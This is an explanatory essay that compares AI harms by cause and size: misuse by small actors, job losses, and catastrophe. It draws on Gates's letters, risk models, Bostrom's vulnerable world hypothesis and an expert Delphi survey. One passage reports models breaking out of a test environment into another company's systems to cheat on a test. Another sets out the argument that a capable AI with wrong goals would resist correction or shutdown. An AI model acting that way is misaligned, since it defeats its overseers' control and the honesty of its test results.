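# Misuse by individuals, economic disruption and catastrophe: which AI harms are most likely, and which are largest

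## The question and the three kinds of harm

In January 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published his annual letter on the year ahead. He is mostly hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI), which he expects to speed up work on medicine, farming and schooling. But he also names the use of AI by "bad actors" and disruption of the job market as two big challenges for the next decade. Pringle (2026) reprinted the letter in *Fortune* as *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*.

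People who worry about AI disagree about which harm is the main one. Some expect most of the harm to come from criminals and small groups whom AI makes more capable, and some are most concerned about lost jobs and income. Others are most concerned about catastrophes that kill very many people or do irreversible damage, whoever or whatever causes them. The choice matters in practice because the remedies differ: a retraining fund does nothing against a pathogen, and tighter safeguards on AI models do little for a clerk who is out of work. Part of the disagreement is about what "the main harm" means, since it can be the most probable harm or the one with the greatest expected size, and those may be different.

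### Three kinds of harm

A *small malicious actor* is a person or small group who sets out to do harm without the resources of a state. Most of what such people do with AI is petty or squalid. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that, in the week of Gates's letter, Britain's Technology Secretary told Elon Musk's xAI to deal "urgently" with a surge of sexualised images of women and children that its tool Grok had generated without their consent.

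*Economic dislocation* means losses of jobs, earnings or bargaining power that AI causes, including losses that people later recover from. International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'* quotes an everyday example from an essay Gates published in August 2026, in which an employer replaces an accounting worker with a bot. If she finds an equally good job six months later, the six months before that still count as economic dislocation.

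A *catastrophe* is a single event, or a linked series of events, with very large losses. The closest recent comparison is the Covid pandemic, which AI did not cause. The threshold for "very large" varies. Two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Surveys of experts use their own thresholds.

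Gates became more pessimistic about jobs during the year. In January he wrote that the effects were hard to model. AI makes software developers at least twice as efficient, he said, but that also makes code cheaper, which increases demand for it. By August he was predicting "far fewer" jobs than today unless governments step in, according to *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026). In the meantime he had looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and he says in an interview that its abilities shocked him (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

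Gates's argument has two steps. Earlier technologies took over some work and left new work that needed human thought, whereas AI can also do the thinking. And because AI spreads through the whole economy at once, no industry can absorb many of the workers another lets go. The argument depends mostly on the second step. If one large field remains in which people are cheaper or customers prefer them, displaced workers have somewhere to go, and Gates's own proposal of "Human Reserved" jobs, closed to machines, would create such a field by law. Gates is a well-placed observer, but this is a prediction, and he concedes that it is "a hell of a claim". In an open letter to Congress in December, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety*, he granted that the effect so far is small relative to the whole labour market, but added that waiting until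 it is much larger would be too late.

### Cause and size

The three kinds of harm overlap because "bad actors" and "job losses" name causes, while "catastrophe" names a size. In his January letter, Gates's example of a bad actor is a non-government group that uses open-source AI tools to design a bioterror weapon, which he rates a greater risk than a natural pandemic. Such an attack would be both misuse by a small malicious actor and a catastrophe. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about which harm ranks first, depending on how they classify it. Counting it as misuse makes misuse an enormous harm, while counting it as catastrophe leaves misuse with little more than scams, extortion and fake images.

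A deep enough economic collapse can also be a catastrophe. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent'* reports that Gates's August essay raises the prospect of unemployment that, unlike in an ordinary downturn, would not recover on its own. In December he pointed Congress to the Great Depression and the Covid pandemic, as Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. His comparison is to the scale of the government's response, and is not a forecast that unemployment will reach 1930s levels.

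Gates's January pair leaves out harm caused by AI systems that fail or act against their instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, sorts AI risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It puts scams and biological weapons under malicious use, and unreliability and loss of human control under malfunctions. Catastrophe has no category of its own because it can result from any of the three.

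Crossing cause with size gives six cells.

| Cause | Many small losses | One very large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small malicious actor | Scams, blackmail, sexual images of people who never agreed to them | A small group designs and releases a pathogen that starts a pandemic |
| Economic change | An accounting worker loses her job to a bot and takes a worse-paid one | Mass unemployment that does not recover and brings down public finances |
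| AI acting against instructions or failing | A software agent deletes files that its user told it to keep | People lose control of AI systems that run vital services and cannot regain it |

The bottom row already has real cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*). No criminal had asked them to do this. The break-in belongs in the left-hand column because it affected one company, and it may also count as a *near miss*, an event that could have led to great harm but did not.

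The columns are cruder than the rows, because many small losses can add up to more than one large one. Anterola and colleagues cite figures from the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, which recorded $16.6 billion of losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. The average was a little over $19,000 per complaint, but the total was more than sixteen times the amount at which damage from one incident counts as catastrophic under California's law. No single theft comes near that threshold, and the law applies it to each incident separately.

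Small losses might also turn into a large one. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or its prospects, must be a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that lesser harms could also slowly weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces a similar idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that such a decline might take a long time and still depend on choices made early. On Kasirzadeh's view, but not on Ord's, a rising count of frauds and layoffs is itself some evidence about catastrophe.

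### Four questions about each harm

Nobody can say which harm is most probable without specifying its size and a period. Someone will almost certainly commit fraud with AI this year, and at least one person will almost certainly lose a job to it. Whether an AI-designed pathogen will kill more than 50 people before 2030 is also a well-defined question, but its probability is hard to estimate. Gates specified a period in October 2026, when he told CNN that the next year's bad surprises would come mainly from cyberattacks by criminals using the latest models without safeguards. He said the big impact of AI getting out of control was "years away", according to International Business Times' *Gates Warns That AI Cyberattacks Will Bring "a Lot of Negative Surprises"*. He ranked these dangers by date, so the later one may still be larger.

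If we ignore how likely each harm is, those in the right-hand column are the largest by definition, but they vary enormously in size. In 2017 Gates said a respiratory virus could kill more than 30 million people in under a year, according to *Бил Гейтс с мрачна прогноза* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. That is more than 600,000 times the threshold of 50 victims that the two state laws set for a catastrophe.

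*Expected harm* is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its size, so a rare event can outrank a certain one if it is large enough. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk this way, over a stated period, and draws on guidance from the American standards institute NIST, which also combines likelihood with magnitude. Loose talk of "risk" blurs the distinction between probability and size. According to Стандарт's paraphrase of an interview with MIT Technology Review, Gates rated bioterrorism about 50 times scarier and more likely than a natural pandemic. If the paraphrase is accurate, one number covers both size and probability, so the expected harm might be 50 times as great, or 2,500 times if the factor applies to each.

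Adding up losses leaves out who bears them. A loss of $20,000 to each of a thousand workers comes to the same total as a loss of $20 million to one insurer, but hardly anyone would call the two equally bad. Gates often returns to this point. He wrote in August that the people who most need time to adjust have the least of it, and one of his examples was someone earning $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. In later remarks in Business Today's *'AI could unleash 20 years of disruption'*, he expects abundance in the end, but only after a 20-year transition with winners and losers. A pandemic would spread its losses differently and reach people who have never used AI.

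### What AI adds to a harm, and what its benefits offset

Fraud, layoffs and epidemics all existed before AI. *Attributable harm* is the part of a harm that would not have happened without AI. The idea rests on a common philosophical account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states briefly that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. If a swindler who would have got $10,000 out of a victim by ordinary email gets $15,000 with a cloned voice, $5,000 of the loss is attributable to AI. For whole classes of attack, Anterola and colleagues subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. AI can add to the expected harm through more attempts, more successes per attempt or greater damage per success.

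It is hard to decide how much harm to subtract, because nobody observes the world without AI. Companies that attribute layoffs to AI may have other reasons, such as past over-hiring, that would look worse to admit. In a January 2026 note quoted by Pringle, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some were trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect, because they miss firms that quietly stop hiring juniors.

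The baseline is in dispute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether it should be the world with no AI or the world with today's AI, and whether today's AI should include a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors'. If each new model only has to be little worse than the models already released, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against that practice for this reason. The world without AI is the better baseline for comparing whole kinds of harm. The increase should also be measured in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

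*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control over AI has no baseline in the ordinary sense, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. All of the harm is therefore attributable to AI, while only a share of the harm from fraud is. A comparison that uses total losses for every harm will therefore overstate crime and layoffs relative to loss of control.

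Attributable harm is still *gross* harm, meaning the damage AI does before subtracting its benefits. *Net* harm is what remains after subtracting them. When Gates told Axios in August that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", he was making the stronger claim that the harm would outweigh the cures, cheaper services and better schooling he also expects. A person can believe that AI will do great gross harm and still think it is worth having.

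Netting benefits against harms works tolerably well for the economy as a whole, where cheaper goods and new demand may make up for what displaced workers lose. But the workers themselves are not compensated unless someone transfers money to them. In biology, the same capability can bring both benefit and harm, since what helps to find a vaccine may also help to design a disease. Netting can fail altogether when harms are irreversible, because people who have died cannot receive later benefits.

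### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all six cells of the grid. Records accumulate in the left-hand column, where harm happens every day, but there are none for a pandemic that nobody has started. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

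Theory predicts how each harm should grow as AI improves, but its predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Expert forecasts give probabilities for events that have never happened, though nobody can yet check how accurate forecasters are about the rarest ones. Experiments measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it, for instance with only a search engine. Crime statistics and incident databases count what people report or journalists notice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, uses an AI incident monitor maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Case reports can follow one crime or one disobedient AI agent step by step, but they don't show how common such cases are. Labour-market data track jobs and pay in *exposed occupations*, where current AI systems can do or speed up many of the tasks.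 Studies of earlier job losses, which AI did not cause, show how losing a job harmed people over the following years.

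## Theory: how each kind of harm grows as AI improves

The three harms grow at different rates as AI improves. Fraud can grow smoothly, because each better chatbot makes a scam letter a little more convincing. An attack that needs a dozen difficult steps may stay out of reach for years and then become feasible with one new model. Job losses depend on how quickly employers reorganise their work, which can lag far behind what the technology can do.

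### Misuse as a product of four factors

The expected harm from small malicious actors is the product of four numbers:

*expected harm = would-be attackers × chance that each tries × chance of success × damage per success*

Suppose 1,000 people want to defraud a company, one in ten of them tries, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $20,000. The expected harm is $100,000. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected harm rises about fivefold, to roughly $506,000, although no single increase is large.

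*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to state espionage. It replaces the chance of trying with the number of attempts per attacker per year, because the same attacker may strike many times.

AI can raise the first factor by supplying skills that would-be attackers lack, and the second, attempts per attacker, by making each attempt cheaper. The second effect is limited because an attacker who strikes more often needs more infrastructure and is more likely to be detected. Partly for this reason, attempts per attacker were never the factor that changed most in the estimates of Murray and colleagues. Damage per success rises if AI lets criminals take on richer victims. The estimates did not clearly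 show this for ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The number of attackers targeting small firms rose, but the number targeting large firms hardly changed.

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so small improvements across the steps compound. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the previous step worked. If an attack has ten steps, an 80% chance at each gives an 11% chance of overall success, and a 90% chance at each gives 35%. But if AI makes nine steps certain and the tenth still has a 1% chance, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. In that case, harm can stay flat through several generations of AI and then jump when one of them overcomes the last obstacle. The estimates for attacks on large infrastructure followed this pattern. The AI of autumn 2025 gave no meaningful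 help with sophisticated exploits, but a system able to solve every task in the tests would probably help a lot.

The 2025 systems raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These results are less reliable than they look, because a language model playing five invented experts estimated eight of the scenarios. Nine human experts estimated the other one, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a far larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Experiments that measure uplift directly give better evidence about the chance of success, but little evidence about how many people would try.

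The model also works badly for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The number of attackers without AI is then zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives a forecast of zero. A pandemic started by a small group is close to this case.

Defenders use AI too, and they mostly affect the last two factors. If AI triples the number of attempts and better filters cut the success rate to a third, the total stays the same. Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' use of AI because attackers probably adopt new tools faster, so their estimates tend to be too high in that respect. How well defence can keep up depends on the attack. An email provider can install one better filter for millions of users, and a software company can use AI to find and fix a flaw before criminals exploit it,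 though customers still have to install the fix. Nobody screens the call when a grandfather hears his granddaughter's cloned voice on the telephone. An AI system might quickly design a vaccine against a new pathogen, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

Safeguards on the AI models would add a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Murray and colleagues left it out because users could still bypass the restrictions on even the leading models of 2025 through prompting.

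### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In most crime, each success does modest damage, so the total depends on volume. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if each success did enormous damage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew in advance that a bomb would be so hard to make, and Bostrom attributes the difficulty to luck.

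Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far above the 50 victims in the American state laws.

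A technology can meet that description by being very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because a single release would be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

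Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of such people would help little. Nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many of them it would take to bring civilisation down with a given technology. Halving the number of such people lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the six orders of magnitude below the present number, halving that number removes 0.3/6 of the risk, or 5%. This agrees with his rough figure of 5% or 10%.

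One objection to Bostrom's hypothesis is that it gives no date. "At some point" is compatible with any number of centuries without a catastrophe, so experience can confirm the hypothesis but never count against it. Bostrom calls it an open question and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false. That is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis gives no probability for the next ten years.

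A more practical objection is that people who know how to make a weapon may still be unable to make one. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. They are good evidence that the motive exists, but also that motive, money and years of effort were not enough to succeed. Experiments can partly test whether AI closes the gap between knowing how to make a weapon and making it.

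Critics also object to the remedy. Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings and officers intervene. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would be an ideal tool for a tyranny, and it might radicalise people who would otherwise have harmed nobody. The second worry is smaller by Bostrom's arithmetic, because doubling or halving the number of would-be destroyers barely changes the risk. The first is serious, because a permanent global tyranny would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out almost all the downsides.

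He is more willing to slow particular lines of research. He proposes differential technological development, in which governments and scientists would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For instance, better disease monitoring would arrive before cheap tools for making pathogens. If the protection comes first, the world can survive even if the hypothesis is true.

### Jobs, tasks and the speed of change

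AI can put people out of work without anyone intending harm, so the theory of economic dislocation starts from employers' costs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation has a *displacement effect*, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do and a smaller share of income goes to workers. It also has a *productivity effect*, because cheaper production raises output and therefore demand for workers in the remaining tasks. A *reinstatement effect* follows if new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

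All three effects can occur at one accounting firm. Suppose it buys a bot to enter invoices and lets two clerks go. It lowers its prices, more small businesses become clients, and it needs another adviser to talk to them. Later it hires someone to check the bot's work, a job that did not exist before.

Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of it, so automation can lower wages even as it raises output. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers receive 60%, or 60. If automation lowers their share to 50% and raises output by 10%, to 110, total wages fall to 55. Output would have had to grow by 20% to keep them at 60. If new tasks then bring the share back up to 55%, total wages recover to 60.5, though the people who earn them may not be the people who lost their jobs.

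Better AI isn't necessarily worse for workers. A mediocre phone bot that costs slightly less than human staff displaces all of them but hardly lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies. A much better bot would displace the same staff but leave customers with more money to spend on other things. However, better AI can also compete with workers for the new tasks. In this model, Gates's claim that AI takes over the thinking as well is a prediction that reinstatement will be weak this time. Economists can't use the model to test this prediction, because they have to supply the rate at which new tasks appear.

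Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework mainly describes where the economy ends up. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and varies the speed of adoption, which follows an S-curve. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened and κ is the speed of adoption, then *a* grows at the rate κ*a*(1 − *a*). This rate peaks at κ/4, when half the automation has happened. Suppose AI eventually displaces 20% of workers, whatever the speed. In the worst year, it displaces about 1% of the workforce if κ is 0.2 per year and about 4% if κ is 0.8.

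The outcome then depends on how quickly displaced workers can retrain. Those who are waiting either move into another kind of work or give up looking, and more of them give up when the queue is long and when wages in the jobs they are training for are low. Fast adoption makes both conditions worse, so more people leave the labour force for good. Wages are lower during the transition, as retrained workers crowd into the remaining occupations, and higher afterwards, because so many people have left. Someone who looked only at average wages in the later period would wrongly conclude that fast adoption had been good for workers.

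Each firm in the model adopts AI faster than is best for society because it pays nothing for lengthening the queue for other firms' former employees. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so the model implies that a government that wants rapid adoption should expand retraining first. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a related conclusion about trade and technology. When workers face obstacles to changing jobs, gradual shocks hurt the losers less in the short run, and temporary taxes that slow the change can raise welfare. Displaced workers often cannot borrow against the wages they will earn after retraining, which makes the first months the hardest.

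Levy Yeyati's strongest result depends heavily on his assumption that workers who give up never come back, which guarantees some permanent loss in his model. Real people sometimes return when jobs are plentiful, and only employment data can show how many. His historical parallel is also loose. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913–14, output per worker tripled within eighteen months and annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford responded by more than doubling wages, to five dollars a day. But Ford could not keep his workers, which is nearly the opposite of no longer needing them. These doubts leave intact the modest claim that the same final amount of automation hurts more people if it arrives faster than they can move.

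### Rare losses and the order by expected harm

Catastrophe needs a different kind of theory because its weight in any comparison comes from unlikely events. The invented figures below show how far probability and expected harm can diverge.

| Loss | Chance in a given year | Size if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday losses | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A serious setback | 10% | 30 | 3 |
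| A disaster | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

The everyday losses are the most likely and the disaster the least, but the order reverses when the harms are ranked by expected harm. Between the second row and the third, the probability falls by a factor of 100 while the size grows by a factor of 333, so expected harm, which is their product, rises. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when probability falls this slowly as size increases, so that a few rare events make up much of the total.

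Past averages are then a poor guide to expected harm. The expected harm in the table adds up to 14 a year. But if the years are independent, there is a 95% chance that fifty of them pass without a disaster, and the average loss over that period would be about 4 a year. An analyst with fifty years of good records would therefore probably underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. If the disaster did happen once in those fifty years, the average would be about 200, and the analyst would overestimate the risk.

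Bostrom suggests a severe version of this for weapons of mass destruction. If a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. If each has a one-in-five chance, the expected number of deaths is about 1.8 billion, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of killing everyone. Ordinary cybercrime probably has a heavy tail too. When Murray and colleagues combined their human experts' estimates for ransomware, the average loss was higher than three-quarters of the outcomes the experts thought possible. They suspect that their method still underestimates the extremes, because people find them hard to judge by intuition.

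Irreversible harms are a separate problem because societies can't manage them by trial and error. A country can rebuild after a serious setback and change its rules to prevent another, but nobody can do that after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Even a small annual risk accumulates, and a 0.1% chance each year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Irreversibility is a reason for caution even when the expected harms are equal, since a government that delays a technology needlessly can still adopt it later.

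An obvious objection is that the 0.1% in the table is made up, and that real estimates for AI are not much better. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the argument of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that probabilities of AI catastrophe are a bad foundation for policy because they have no basis comparable to the data insurers use to set prices. Insurers can count the houses that burned down last year, but there is no such count for AI takeovers.

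The reply has merit because the ranking depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster. If the true annual chance is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the disaster's expected harm drops from 10 to 1, level with the everyday losses and below the serious setback. Fifty years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of which estimate is right, since the probability of such a run is 99.5% if the annual chance is 0.01% and 95% if it is 0.1%. Anyone can also make a disaster rank first in this type of argument by assuming a bigger loss.

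Still, being unable to check a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. Anyone who ranks the disaster below the serious setback is also making an estimate, that the disaster's chance is under 0.03%. And confident calculations that an event is nearly impossible can be wrong. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom points out that an earlier calculation, made before the first atomic test, concerned whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that we are lucky the mistake was not in that one. So it makes more sense to ask whether the disaster's chance could plausibly be above 0.03%, where the ranking changes, than to argue over a single figure.

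### Normal technology, or catastrophe first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be a powerful technology that people adopt gradually and keep under control, as they did with electricity. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and deliberately attach no probabilities to it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says that the transformative effects will unfold over decades, and he says of readiness for catastrophe, "We have work to do but we're on track." The two recommend research that reduces uncertainty, and resilience, meaning defences and institutions that help whatever AI turns out to be like. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI is in fact a normal technology.

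If they are right about speed, the other harms shrink as well. Slow adoption means a low κ in Levy Yeyati's model, so workers have time to move. It also gives defenders years to catch up with each new kind of attack. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also disputes that AI progress has firm speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems they haven't managed to align with their own goals.

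A median forecast can also be correct and still miss most of the expected harm. In the table above, nine years out of ten bring only the everyday losses, so someone who predicted only those every year would usually be right but would miss 13 of the 14 units of expected harm. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, makes a similar objection. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be more right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but denies that this is the question that matters, and it names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restrictions also carry a risk of extreme harm, for example if they concentrate the technology in a few hands. That is a good argument against particular restrictions, but it does not show that the tail of AI risk is thin.

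Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are the best-known scientists to put catastrophe first among AI harms. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue, roughly, that companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at most tasks and act on their own, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off would stop it from achieving them, so it could cause a catastrophe without criminal misuse or a slow decline.

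Competition makes it harder for developers to stop. Bostrom imagines that the builders of the atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that a test would end all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. AI companies that believe a rival will build the same system anyway are in a similar position. The weakest step in the argument is from a system with the wrong goals to one that people cannot stop, which depends on abilities such as deception and long-term planning, and on how much access people give the system.

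### Economic change as a route to catastrophe

On another view, economic harm can contribute to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* uses the term *accumulative* risk for lesser harms that weaken a society until some trigger brings it down, and *decisive* risk for a sudden takeover. Suppose a society can withstand shocks up to a size of 100, shocks above 100 come once a century, and shocks above 50 come twice as often. If years of fraud, distrust and unemployment weaken the society until it can withstand only 50, then together they have doubled its risk of collapse, even though no single fraud or layoff would cause one.

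*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path through the labour market. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system or decision is responsible, the paper concludes that much of the protection has to come from how societies integrate AI and provide for people's needs.

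In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that gradual improvement of AI could end in an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile system. Governments and companies have had to take people's interests into account partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens, and people lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives. This fits one of the routes to devastation in Bostrom's typology, in which a great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful action, such as burning fossil fuels. An employer, for example, has a strong commercial reason to replace a clerk with a bot, and doing so causes little damage on its own.

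In the task model, this argument could fail if new tasks keep appearing that people do better than AI, or that customers prefer people to do, because labour would then keep a substantial share of income and people would keep much of their leverage. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires that too few such tasks appear across most of the economy, which is a much stronger condition than heavy job losses in a few occupations.

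*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues share another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The two trends could slow each other. Millions of unemployed people would buy less, which would remove some of the reason to automate, and they could vote for governments that tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these checks weaken over time, because people lose influence as their labour and taxes matter less. Much then depends on whether job losses become severe enough to provoke a response while voters and workers can still impose one.

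## Expert surveys and forecasts

The theories above describe how each harm would grow, but they don't give probabilities for the next few years. To estimate these, researchers have asked people who study AI risk and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The answers for 2030 range from less than 0.1% to 21%, all for events called catastrophes.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

The broadest comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants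 included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from financial firms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Each expert did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations do nothing new about AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take cost-effective measures.

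On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%) and a 12% chance with mitigations. They gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance with mitigations. The business-as-usual figure for inequality and unemployment is not in the text of the paper, but it is probably between 11% and 19%. Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, and the largest falls in the chance of catastrophe, of 8 to 10 points, were for other risks.

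Fraud and scams, a category that includes plagiarism, impersonation and sexual images, ranked lower. With mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five remained above 10%. Fraud was not one of the five, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. By the same reasoning as for inequality, its chance under business as usual was probably below 18%.

The panel thought AI-assisted weapons and hacking somewhat more likely than economic harm to become catastrophic by 2030 if nobody does more about either. With mitigations, it rated the two about equally likely, as a one-point difference is not meaningful in a survey of this size. One expert suggested that inequality might be hard to reduce because it is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Saeri and colleagues are more cautious about why the estimate for weapons and hacking fell further. Mitigations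 may work better against those risks or may already be under way, or the higher starting estimate may have left more room for a drop. Their data cannot separate these explanations. They also left each expert to decide what "pragmatic" measures would be.

At the end, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. They did not agree on the main harm. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Neither inequality and unemployment nor fraud was among the five most chosen.

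### Limits of the Delphi figures

The experts gave probabilities only for the fields in which they claimed expertise. Eighty-four claimed it for weapons and cyberattacks, 93 for fraud and 66 for inequality and unemployment. Differences between the risks may therefore partly reflect how readily each group uses the word "catastrophic". People who already think engineered pathogens are a grave danger are also more likely to make a career of studying them. Everyone voted on every risk in the vote on top concerns, which avoids this problem, and weapons ranked high there too. The vote can't correct the percentages, though, and it has its own selection problem, because a fifth of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues are known to have approached by invitation or referral completed the survey, and others volunteered.

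The category of weapons and cyberattacks is also much wider than misuse by small malicious actors. It covers a government's autonomous weapons programme as well as one person with an off-the-shelf chatbot. The experts gave the whole category 21% on average, so their average estimate for catastrophes that small actors cause with weapons or hacking would be no higher, but the survey doesn't show how much lower it would be. A separate category, "dangerous capabilities", scored 21.5% and covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or AI systems with the wrong goals. A pathogen that a sect designed with AI could count under both categories.

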